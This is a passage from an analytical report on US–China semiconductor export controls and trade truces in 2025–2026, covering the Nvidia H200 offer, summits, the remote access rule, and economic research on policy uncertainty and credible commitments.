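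Fear of tampering gave Beijing another reason for caution. Its internet regulator had already complained of supposed back doors in the H20, and the January rule required an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment of H200s before it left for China. The laboratory's job was to confirm the chip's specifications, but a suspicious regulator could not be sure it did nothing else. The regulator might also have disliked giving BIS a list of Chinese cloud customers. Beijing could have raised these objections even if it had expected a long-lasting supply.

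Chinese officials may have been bargaining too. They discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, and by December Washington was offering a much better chip. Even if they had not planned this, they could reasonably conclude that refusing had worked and that Washington might offer a Blackwell chip next. What happened after January 2026 is evidence against this explanation, because Washington did not improve its offer and Beijing did not loosen its position much. However, a patient negotiator would not expect results so soon.

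### The Beijing summit

Trump made his planned spring visit to Beijing in May 2026, and Huang was among the business leaders who travelled with him. The visit was the obvious opportunity for either government to settle what would happen to the H200. About ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chip, but none had received one.

The main institutional result was an agreement to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, standing bodies where officials from the two governments can discuss trade and investment between summits. They could offer a place to settle disputes, which the Geneva agreement had lacked. But the White House described the Board of Trade as a way to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. The disputes that nearly ended the Geneva truce were over magnets, chip-design software and Huawei's processors, most of which both governments consider sensitive.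 The board could therefore work well for years on goods such as soybeans and aircraft without reducing the chance of another sudden chip control.

The two governments published different accounts of the summit, as they had after Busan. The White House emphasized what China would buy and said China would address American concerns about rare earth shortages. Beijing emphasized tariff cuts by both sides and a calmer relationship overall. As with the truce, either government could later accuse the other of breaking a promise that appeared only in the accuser's own account. Rare earths were the most likely subject of such a dispute, because China's controls on them stayed largely in place after the summit.

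Export controls on chips were almost absent from both accounts, and Greer, the trade representative, said they had not been a major topic. The Americans had little to gain from raising them, because they had already made their offer and opponents in Congress were watching for a bigger one. Beijing's silence is more informative, because China had complained about the chip controls at nearly every high-level meeting since 2022 and Trump had shown that he would relax them. If China's leaders had badly wanted American chips in quantity, they could have approved the waiting orders or asked for better terms. One explanation for why they did neither is industrial policy. They may equally have thought that Trump would demand something in return for a concession that he or his successor could withdraw by letter. In either case, permission to buy Nvidia's chips had lost much of its value as something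 to offer China.

### Lutnick's olive branch

Lutnick drew the same conclusion in public four months later. At a press conference in early September, after a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, a reporter asked whether Trump might consider easing technology controls at an expected meeting with Xi. "I don't think so," Lutnick replied, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026). He said that Trump had offered the H200 and similar chips from AMD, and that Beijing had expressed concerns about the offer. "The president showed an olive branch, and it hasn't been taken up," he said, "so I think we're just gonna let it go."

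Washington had not presented the H200 offer as an olive branch in December. Trump spoke then about American jobs and taxpayers, and Lutnick had said in 2025 that the purpose of selling older chips was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing had no particular reason to feel indebted for a sale on which the US Treasury would collect 25 percent. Calling the offer a gesture of goodwill after it had failed also allowed Lutnick to blame China for rejecting it.

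His practical conclusion was sounder than his description. If Beijing was refusing the H200 to protect Huawei, it might have refused an even better chip too, and relaxing the controls further would have reduced US security somewhat with no diplomatic return. If Beijing was refusing because it doubted that the supply would last, Washington needed to make its existing offer more dependable, which the commerce secretary was not doing when he talked of letting the offer go.

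Lutnick was also slightly early in declaring the offer dead. He was right about the sales Nvidia had reported by then, which were tiny. But Chinese companies bought at least two and a half times as much in the quarter when he spoke as in the previous one, and Nvidia stopped shipping only after that.

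## Short extensions and a new chip rule before the Shenzhen summit, September to December 2026

Soon after Lutnick gave up on the H200 offer in September 2026, the two governments had to decide the future of the Busan truce, which would run out on 10 November. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. Three days later, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. He said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods.

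MOFCOM confirmed the extension on 28 September and said the pause would give companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", as The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported. However, two months of stability does little to help companies make long-term decisions, such as where to build a factory.

Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) kept the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January. BIS added that it would consider the public comments on that rule in a later rulemaking. MOFCOM extended its suspension of the October 2025 mineral controls to 10 January in a short statement without further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until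 January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licences for seven other rare earths remain in force.

### What the length of a truce reveals

| Agreed | Expiry | Length | What happened during the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2025 | August 2025 | 90 days | Nearly collapsed within three weeks; repaired in London |
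| Renewal, August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 90 days | Affiliates rule and Chinese mineral controls |
| Busan, October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | One year | Neither side revived its suspended rules |
| Washington, September 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Two months | Remote access rule in the second week |

The length of a truce is probably a poor measure of trust. The Busan truce was four times as long as the one before it, and the September 2026 extension was the shortest of the series, even though it followed the best-kept truce. The short extension has simpler explanations than a loss of trust. Desrochers, Kine and colleagues (2026) observed in *Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi* that it kept relations stable until well after the American midterm elections. Czin had objected to a truce that expired around those elections, and the new date removed that problem. Bessent also had reason to keep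 the deadline close if he wanted a larger agreement, and Trump and Xi expected to meet twice more before January.

The length of the term binds each side only loosely. BIS extended its suspension without notice or public comment, and could end it the same way. But the term determines what happens if neither government acts. The truce holds until 10 January unless one of them breaks it. On that date, the affiliates rule and the Chinese controls come back unless both governments act to stop them.

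Short terms can therefore make a truce more fragile even when trust stays the same. Suppose each renewal has a 95 percent chance of going through. A truce renewed once a year has a 95 percent chance of surviving the year, but one renewed every two months needs six renewals, so its chance is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. This calculation optimistically assumes that a bad month does not affect the next renewal.

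How the two sides carry out their promises is better evidence of distrust. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that the Chinese "have learned their lesson" and would now fulfil promises "step by step" instead of all at once, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). He now works for a think tank and does not speak for the government, but the record fits his description. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, had delivered only a fraction of its other farm purchases, and was still shipping far fewer rare earths than before the trade war escalated. Delivering in stages limits China's losses if Washington breaks its word. It also leaves China something to withhold, so China could also act this way if it trusted Washington well enough and only wanted better terms.

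### The remote access rule

American chip controls mostly apply to the chips themselves. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a Malaysian or Thai data centre and train its models over the internet. On 16 November, while Trump was on his way to Asia, BIS released a rule to restrict such rentals. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule also applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary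 in Singapore.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the performance measure that BIS uses for chips, or roughly 760 H200s or 333 Blackwell B200s. That is well below the thousands of processors needed to train a large model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer across several sites. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese firm needs a licence when it does so.

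BIS also singled out Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as places from which smugglers were likely to send chips on to China. Shipments of advanced chips to those five countries now need a licence regardless of the customer. Sales to American companies operating data centres there are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

| Buyer and use | Licence under the new rule? |
| --- | --- |
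| American cloud company fills its Malaysian data centre and has no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter reports the sale |
| Malaysian company buys the same chips for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| German data centre rents 500 H200s to a Chinese AI company (7.9 million points) | No |
| The same data centre rents it 1,000 (15.8 million points) | Yes |

Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less dangerous. Morrison Foerster calls it the "commercial recommender exception", which suggests that it covers software that recommends products and videos to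 users. It probably does not cover everything companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance do with rented chips, since both also develop large AI models.

### A late replacement and a surprise

The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it, but left it formally in place for 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure during this time which parts still applied. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

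Companies had further warning in the spring. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to firms with Chinese headquarters or parents, even if the receiving firm was in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023. The November 2026 rule added chips that such firms only rent, a step that companies following BIS since 2023 could have anticipated.

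So the rule was overdue in substance, but several of its details were unexpected. Morrison Foerster writes that some of the revisions were "generally anticipated" but others were not, and it calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable. A Singaporean operator that had signed a contract with a Chinese customer in good faith learned on a Monday that it would need permission to continue. Nobody in Beijing could have predicted from the May guidance that Washington would release the rule in the week of a summit.

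It is less clear whether Washington broke a promise. Neither government's published account of Busan contains a general American commitment to stop issuing chip controls, and no official text confirms the earlier pause that Rapp-Hooper described. BIS formally kept its word by extending the suspension of the affiliates rule on 9 November, but ten days later it put into force a different rule that also reaches companies through their owners. A Chinese official who thought Busan was about avoiding new restrictions during the talks would not be persuaded by the distinction between the two rules. The two sides had disagreed in the same way over Geneva.

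### Two views of China in one cabinet

Events in Washington explain the timing better than a deliberate attempt to gain leverage does. It could still have been such an attempt, since Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, as AsiaOne points out.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule came out, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. Press reports allege that American intelligence suspects her of spying for China and that chips may have reached China illegally through Megaspeed. None of this is proven. Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws, and China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation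 and competition* (2026). Still, the scandal made it much harder for anyone in the administration to defend keeping the existing rules. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been leading advocates of selling chips to China and that "the pendulum is swinging in the other direction".

Officials had been arguing about this for months. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes a White House meeting on 5 November, based on six unnamed sources. Bessent, Greer, Secretary of State Rubio and Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted action against companies suspected of diverting chips. Lutnick alone warned that it would "start a trade war with China". Trump sided with the majority, as the sources said he had done in May and August, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back". The Commerce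 Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The sources plainly wanted to damage Lutnick, so their account of his motives deserves some caution. But Bessent spoke publicly about part of the dispute on 13 November, saying that four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that Commerce, which was in charge of the list, had not.

The Commerce Department then disowned its own rule in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Asked about the dispute on 16 November, Trump told reporters that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup". He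 called both views "acceptable" and said he had no plans to replace Lutnick, who joined him on the trip.

Chinese officials would have found it hard that week to work out whom to believe. In 2025, Lutnick had offended Beijing by talking about addiction, while Bessent had negotiated the truce and his department had been surprised by the effects of the affiliates rule. Now Bessent's department had written a chip control, and Lutnick was worrying about a trade war.

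Suppose Beijing thinks that an American assurance has a 90 percent chance of holding if one camp prevails and a 30 percent chance if the other does, and has no idea which will. Its estimate of *a* is then the average, 0.6. With the earlier figures of R = 10 and t = 0.9, the most it would concede is 5, compared with 8 if it could be sure of the friendlier camp. The government's promises would be worth less even if every official were sincere, because the official who makes a promise may lose the next argument.

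Trump's remark probably did little further damage, because anyone who had watched the ZTE and Huawei cases already knew that his advisers disagreed and that he might side with either of them. The press release matters more in practice. BIS will decide who gets a licence under a rule that its own department attributed to others, and neither data centre operators in Malaysia nor officials in Beijing can easily predict how strictly BIS will apply the 90-day deadline. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 20 November that everyone in the administration was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", although the two men had disagreed about those instructions.

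### Beijing's reply

Both Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said which words in any agreement the rule contradicted.

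MOFCOM's threat was conditional and set no date. A week later, on 24 November, the ministry made a concession by extending the suspension of its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to the American military stayed in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing does not appear to have retaliated against the chip rule by the start of December.

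This was a much milder response than in December 2024, when China answered a chip rule within a day, or October 2025, when it took ten days to announce six sets of controls. Beijing had reasons for restraint that did not depend on trusting Washington more. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week and had little wish to disrupt the meeting. The deadline for existing data centres is in February, so Beijing could wait to see how many licences BIS grants. The rule may also help Chinese industrial policy, because a company that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy Huawei's at home. Shen, the former diplomat, said China sees such "noises" as a natural part of the relationship.

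The leaked account of the 5 November meeting gives Beijing an awkward choice. Lutnick had told his colleagues that China would retaliate, and they replied that China was already doing what he feared. Doing nothing would strengthen the officials who think new controls bring no further retaliation, while retaliating hard would prove Lutnick right but give Congress another reason to tighten the rules. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, had already welcomed the rule as "a message to the CCP" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

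### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In an unusually warm welcome, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. That promise depends on both men staying in power, so it offers little assurance about a chip contract that runs past January 2029, when Trump's term ends. The rule that took effect that morning also suggested that the promise did not cover the Commerce Department.

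The summit settled very little about trade or technology. China's foreign ministry said that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had introduced in May, but gave no details. The Chinese account did not mention the truce, rare earths, farm purchases or chip controls. The Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, but the two governments announced no final agreement on the tariff cuts the board was discussing, which would cover $30 billion of goods on each side. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that both governments might prefer to start with easy subjects such as farming, which "can also build more mutual trust", though there is no evidence yet that such trust extends to semiconductors.

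Analysts disagreed about who had gained. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that China had secured more strategic space, including an easing of the technology embargo, and that the US had "gained nothing" strategically. The claim about the embargo seems odd for a week in which Washington tightened its controls, though it fits the year as a whole better. Trivium China's Even Rogers Pay thought that just holding the truce together was a significant step, given the midterms and the Nvidia scandal. Her view of November is more convincing, since a chip rule of this size might well have ended the talks a year earlier.

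Scott Kennedy of CSIS said in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) that the main question was what conditions each side would set for extending the truce beyond January, and that negotiations might run up to the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The deadlines that follow are 10 January for the truce, 27 January for the gallium and germanium suspension, and 17 February for the data centres.

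### Whether chip disputes harm talks on AI risk

The United States and China share an interest in preventing AI accidents and misuse, and the chip dispute would do serious harm if it stopped them from cooperating on this. Their record on this since 2024 is short.

| Date | Talks or understanding on AI | Chip dispute at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva; no joint statement | China used the talks to object to American restrictions |
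| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | New American chip rule 16 days later; Chinese mineral ban the next day |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents | Washington keeps chip controls out of the talks |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Remote access rule takes effect the same day |

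The Geneva talks of 2024 are the best evidence that chip disputes do harm. The American side wanted to discuss risks, the Chinese side wanted to discuss restrictions as well, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office. The other three cases are evidence against this. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement when they imposed new controls on each other a few weeks later. In 2026 the two governments reached an understanding on military AI despite the remote access rule, two days after MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures.

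One difference is that in 2026 Washington separated the two subjects in advance. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the incident alerts in September, and that Greer said they excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China still agreed to the channel within a week. This suggests that Beijing wanted the channel for its own sake, or at least did not think it could trade its agreement for concessions on chips. But AI had also become far more capable since 2024, and a trade truce was in force, so the separation may only partly explain China's agreement.

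The understandings that survived also required very little of either government. Neither had said it wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. By the standards of the July 1914 example, these understandings are cheap talk. They may still be useful, because cheap talk fails when the speaker gains from misleading the listener, and both governments would lose from an accidental war. Bessent made a similar point on CNBC, saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

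Competition directly limits more ambitious cooperation. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This constrained the AI talks independently of Chinese anger over chips. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the summit, he said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Testing methods can reveal what a model can do, and neither side has much reason to share that with a rival.

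The chip dispute could do the most damage to the incident channel. If a Chinese company lost control of a model running on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a prompt warning would help everyone, but it would also reveal to Washington who was renting the chips, how many, and perhaps that the data centre had no licence. BIS could use that information to cut off the supply. Pauly described this problem, in which cooperating gives away something that invites new pressure. Washington could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, but it has not announced such a promise. Until it does, a Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident has to weigh the danger of staying silent against the risk of losing the chips.

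## Would clear and stable rules serve Washington or Beijing better?

MOFCOM welcomed the September 2026 extension of the truce as a source of stable and predictable policy. Chinese officials object to both strict US rules and US policy reversals, and Washington could address one complaint without addressing the other.

### Four properties of a rule

A rule is clear if buyers can tell from its text what they may buy. It is stable if it stays the same, and predictable if outsiders can foresee changes to it. Leniency is separate from these qualities and refers to how much trade the rule permits.

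The American limit on Blackwell chips is strict but fairly predictable. Trump has hinted at exceptions without making one, so a Chinese company planning a data centre for 2027 can assume that it will not be able to import the chips legally. The policy on the H20 in August 2025 was looser but less predictable. Washington had imposed a licence requirement without warning in April, then agreed to grant licences in return for a share of revenue that no regulation mentioned.

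| Rule | Clear? | Stable? | Could outsiders foresee changes? | Lenient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US limit on Blackwell chips | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| US chip thresholds of October 2023 | Yes | For 18 months | Partly | Allowed the H20 |
| H20 licences from July 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| H200 rule of January 2026 | Mostly | So far | No | Fairly |
| Chinese rare earth licences of April 2025 | The text, not the decisions | The text, not the decisions | No | Depends on the buyer |

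### Believable promises and useful doubts

The first argument for Washington to be predictable is that Chinese negotiators have more reason to concede if they believe a restriction will stay off afterward. In the first example of the assurance inequality, raising that belief from 50 to 90 percent doubled what China would give up, without any new threat from Washington.

More believable promises help Washington only with controls it is willing to trade. They are no use for the Blackwell limit if Washington does not mean to lift it. The gain may also be modest for the controls it does trade. China trusted Washington very little, but it still eased its magnet licences after the London talks and suspended its October rules at Busan because refusing would have been so painful. If China had trusted Washington more, it might have granted magnet licences that lasted longer than six months.

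Some American officials think uncertainty works in their favour. Treasury Secretary Bessent has defended "strategic uncertainty", which means not telling the other side your final position. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, connect this with what Richard Nixon called the madman theory, the idea that an opponent will give way to a leader who seems capable of anything. They think this approach is unlikely to produce better deals, and note that Nikita Khrushchev and Muammar Gaddafi tried it with little success.

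Laboratory evidence gives more support to the idea that unpredictability helps a negotiator. In three experiments published in 2013, Sinaceur and colleagues found that negotiators who alternated between anger and another emotion won larger concessions than those who showed one emotion throughout. Their counterparts felt less in control of the outcome. But the counterparts were in a single short negotiation, so they could not respond as a country can, by spending ten years building a chip industry.

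In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) tested the theory on real leaders. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed to others, then compared their records in crises and in general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis starts. A reputation for madness harmed general deterrence, but in crises it could help or harm, depending on the conditions. McManus later corrected an error in one variable, which changed all the main regression results but few of the conclusions.

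The harm probably comes from a commitment problem. Perceived madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit to peace, according to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk McManus gave at CEIBS, a business school. *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, another 2019 article by McManus, argues that the most useful reputation is for caring to an extreme degree about a single issue while calculating normally about everything else. *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions* (Li 2025) argues that leaders with a reputation for madness are less likely to give in to sanctions. That argument is about the leaders being sanctioned, so it is little guide to how Beijing responds when an erratic leader imposes sanctions.

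None of this research is about export controls, but the inequality suggests how it might apply to them. Volatility raises *t*, the chance that a government carries out its threat, and lowers *a*, the chance that it keeps its promise afterwards. It helps the government only where *t* has room to rise. Military threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would badly hurt the government making them. A BIS letter is easy to send and takes effect in a day, so Beijing already believes the threat of one. If *t* is 0.95, *a* is 0.6 and *R* is 10, China will concede up to 5.5. If volatility raises *t* to 1 but lowers *a* to 0.5, the limit falls to 5.

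Tariff threats may be different. A further 100 percent tariff in November 2025 would have hurt many Americans, so Beijing had some reason to doubt the threat. Trump's reputation may have made it more believable, but that advantage probably wears off. A commentary in Asia Times argues that unpredictability loses its power to coerce once people expect it.

Bessent's own definition is also narrower than the madman theory. A negotiator can hide how little he would accept and still keep every agreement he signs. Doubt about Washington's final terms is a normal part of bargaining, but doubt about whether it will honour them afterwards lowers *a*. The studies give no good reason for a government that intends to make more than one deal to create the second kind of doubt.

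### What companies gain when a threat disappears

Handley and Limão's *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) provides the best-known measurement of how much the threat of higher tariffs can suppress trade, based on China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Throughout the 1990s the United States charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods, but it had to renew this treatment every year, and the House of Representatives voted three times to end it. If Congress had ended it, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from about 4 percent to about 31 percent. Once China joined the WTO, Washington made the low tariffs permanent, which removed this threat but barely changed the rates Chinese exporters paid.

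The threatened increase varied greatly between products, so Handley and Limão could compare how fast Chinese exports grew between 2000 and 2005 in products that had faced large and small threatened increases. Exports grew faster where the threat had been larger. Using a model of how firms decide to enter a foreign market, they estimated that removing the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States in those years. American consumers gained as much from the resulting lower prices as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

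A tariff can have this effect even if nobody ever imposes it. Suppose a firm must spend 30 to enter a market and will then earn 10 a year for five years, unless a tariff increase permanently ends its earnings. With no threat of an increase, it expects to earn 50 and enters. If the tariff has a 20 percent chance of rising each year, the firm's expected earnings are 10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵), or about 27, and it stays out. At a 10 percent chance, they are about 37, and it enters.

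There are several reasons to doubt that a firm promise on chips would produce a similar boom. In 2001 the Chinese government wanted its firms to sell more in America, whereas in 2026 it was holding back firms that wanted to buy American chips. Handley and Limão's result is an average over thousands of products and many independent exporters, while only a few companies sell AI chips and one government decides whether the buyers may have them. The tariff promise also rested on a statute and on membership of an organisation with reciprocal obligations. No equivalent exists for security controls, and Washington would be unlikely to accept one.

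The 2001 policy was also meant to increase trade. A security control exists to prevent some trade, so an American official might regard a rise in chip sales as a drawback of stability. Even the 2001 policy hurt some Americans. Using the same differences between products, Pierce and Schott found in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016) that American industries lost more jobs where the policy had removed a larger threat of tariff increases.

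However, the threat of an export control may deter investment more than the threat of a tariff, because an export control can block a sale completely while a tariff makes it more expensive.

*Anxiety or Pain?* (Benguria and colleagues, 2022) measures the harm to firms during the dispute itself, using language about uncertain trade policy in the annual reports of listed Chinese companies. A typical increase in a firm's uncertainty, one standard deviation, went with cuts of 1.4 percent in investment and 2.7 percent in research spending. These averages may not hold for chipmakers, so they are weak support for a hawkish American policy of keeping China guessing. Most of the firms are nowhere near the chip industry, and Beijing pays its chipmakers to do more research when foreign supply looks doubtful.

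*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024) finds that when BIS restricted sales to an American supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier's shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market. The total loss in market value was about $130 billion. The suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and there was little sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. Lower sales to listed customers are the intended effect of the controls, but the retreat from unlisted customers looks more like fear that they would be listed next, and clearer rules could have prevented some of it.

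### What buyers do with a warning

Companies can also use a warning to escape a rule by stockpiling before it takes effect. The Chinese internet companies that ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips in 2023 were not unusual. Huawei's inventories rose by 73 percent to 167 billion yuan in 2019, the year BIS listed it. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory and that they had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from that product in the first half of the year.

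Chipmaking equipment is the clearest example of sales rising after advance notice of a restriction. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits on silicon. In mid-2023, the Dutch government announced that exporting some of them would require a license, two months before the requirement began. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders for less advanced machines, partly because other customers had postponed theirs, so the warning did not cause the whole increase. Still, a machine delivered between the announcement of a restriction and its start can make chips for decades.

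How much advance notice weakens an export ban depends on the product. Suppose a buyer normally orders 10,000 chips a month and learns 60 days ahead that a three-year ban is coming. If it triples its orders, it gets 40,000 extra chips, about 11 percent of the 360,000 that the ban will block. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so Washington might accept that much stockpiling in exchange for orderly contracts. Giving the same notice for lithography machines would be unwise because they stay useful for longer.

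Surprise does not prevent stockpiling either. A buyer who thinks a ban could come any day has a reason to hold large stocks all the time. Huawei had no formal notice of its listing, but it had seen what happened to ZTE.

Published numerical limits create a second way around the rules, because companies can design chips to fit them. Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and then the H20 to meet the limits in force at the time. Officials can reduce this problem by choosing limits that closely match the danger, since selling a chip that doesn't pose the danger does no harm. That becomes difficult when technology changes. The October 2023 limits covered computing performance and density. By early 2025, developers were using much more computing power to run models that reason at length before answering. Fast memory matters a great deal for that task, and the H20 had it. The reversal in April 2025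 was abrupt, but BIS had a real gap to close. It failed by notifying one company by letter and leaving the published thresholds unchanged.

### Whether security controls can stay above trade

Washington also needs to be consistent so that others accept its claim to be acting for security. The world's main trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets states restrict trade to protect their security, and the United States relies on this exception for its chip controls. A WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that governments must invoke the exception in good faith. A control that Washington had just traded for a concession on minerals would be awkward to defend under that standard. The legal risk is small, because Washington rejects such rulings and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

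The damage to Washington's ability to persuade its allies may be larger. The Netherlands and Japan gave up equipment sales in 2023 partly because Washington argued that advanced Chinese chips were a military danger. A Dutch minister has a harder time repeating that argument to ASML while the US Treasury collects 25 percent on H200 sales to China.

The objection to keeping security controls out of negotiations is that rivals have long bargained over security. Washington and Moscow negotiated missile limits for decades without implying that the missiles were harmless, but they mostly exchanged limits on weapons for limits on weapons. The United States could lift a chip control in return for a verified limit on Chinese military AI without undermining the control's security rationale. Lifting it in return for soybean purchases would undermine that rationale, because the purchases would not make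 the chips less dangerous.

### Beijing's interest in steady American rules

Chinese technology companies would gain from clear and stable rules. They could choose between CUDA and Huawei's software once, instead of preparing for both, and sign data centre leases abroad without wondering whether a licence requirement will take effect halfway through.

Whether stable rules would serve Beijing depends on how strict they are. If Washington credibly promised to sell China good chips for ten years, many companies would stay with Nvidia, and officials who want to spend public money on Huawei would have to argue that dependence is dangerous while supply was secure. A credible promise to sell nothing would make the need for domestic chips obvious. Reversals have nearly the same effect, because each one ruins the plans of companies that had adapted to the previous policy. Beijing's planners therefore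 lose little from American volatility as long as China can get enough computing power in the meantime. If it can't, its companies fall behind while they wait for domestic supply. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, mainly because of a shortage of computing power.

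China might also gain bargaining power when American policy changes. Several analysts think Beijing has used these changes to hold out for more. Khawam quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as calling China's refusal to allow H200 imports "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Washington has not raised its offer since, but if McGuire was right, a fixed American limit would have served both governments by ending Beijing's wait for a better offer.

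### Chinese opacity and the rare earth buyers

Beijing asks Washington for predictability but offers little itself. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese economic sanctions, explains one advantage of vagueness. Many of these sanctions punish foreign governments over political disputes, such as those about Taiwan, that the security exception in trade law does not cover. If Beijing never announces a sanction, it can deny that one exists. This reasoning fits window guidance and slow customs inspections better than the mineral rules of 2025, which MOFCOM published and justified in the language of the security exception. Under those rules, Beijing can still deny that it is using the pace of licensing as a sanction.

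Vague rules also give Beijing flexibility. MOFCOM can license enough magnets for an American car maker to keep its factory open and none for a defence supplier, and it can change how much each receives before a summit. The drawback is that every foreign buyer, including friendly ones, has to consider what would happen if the licences stopped.

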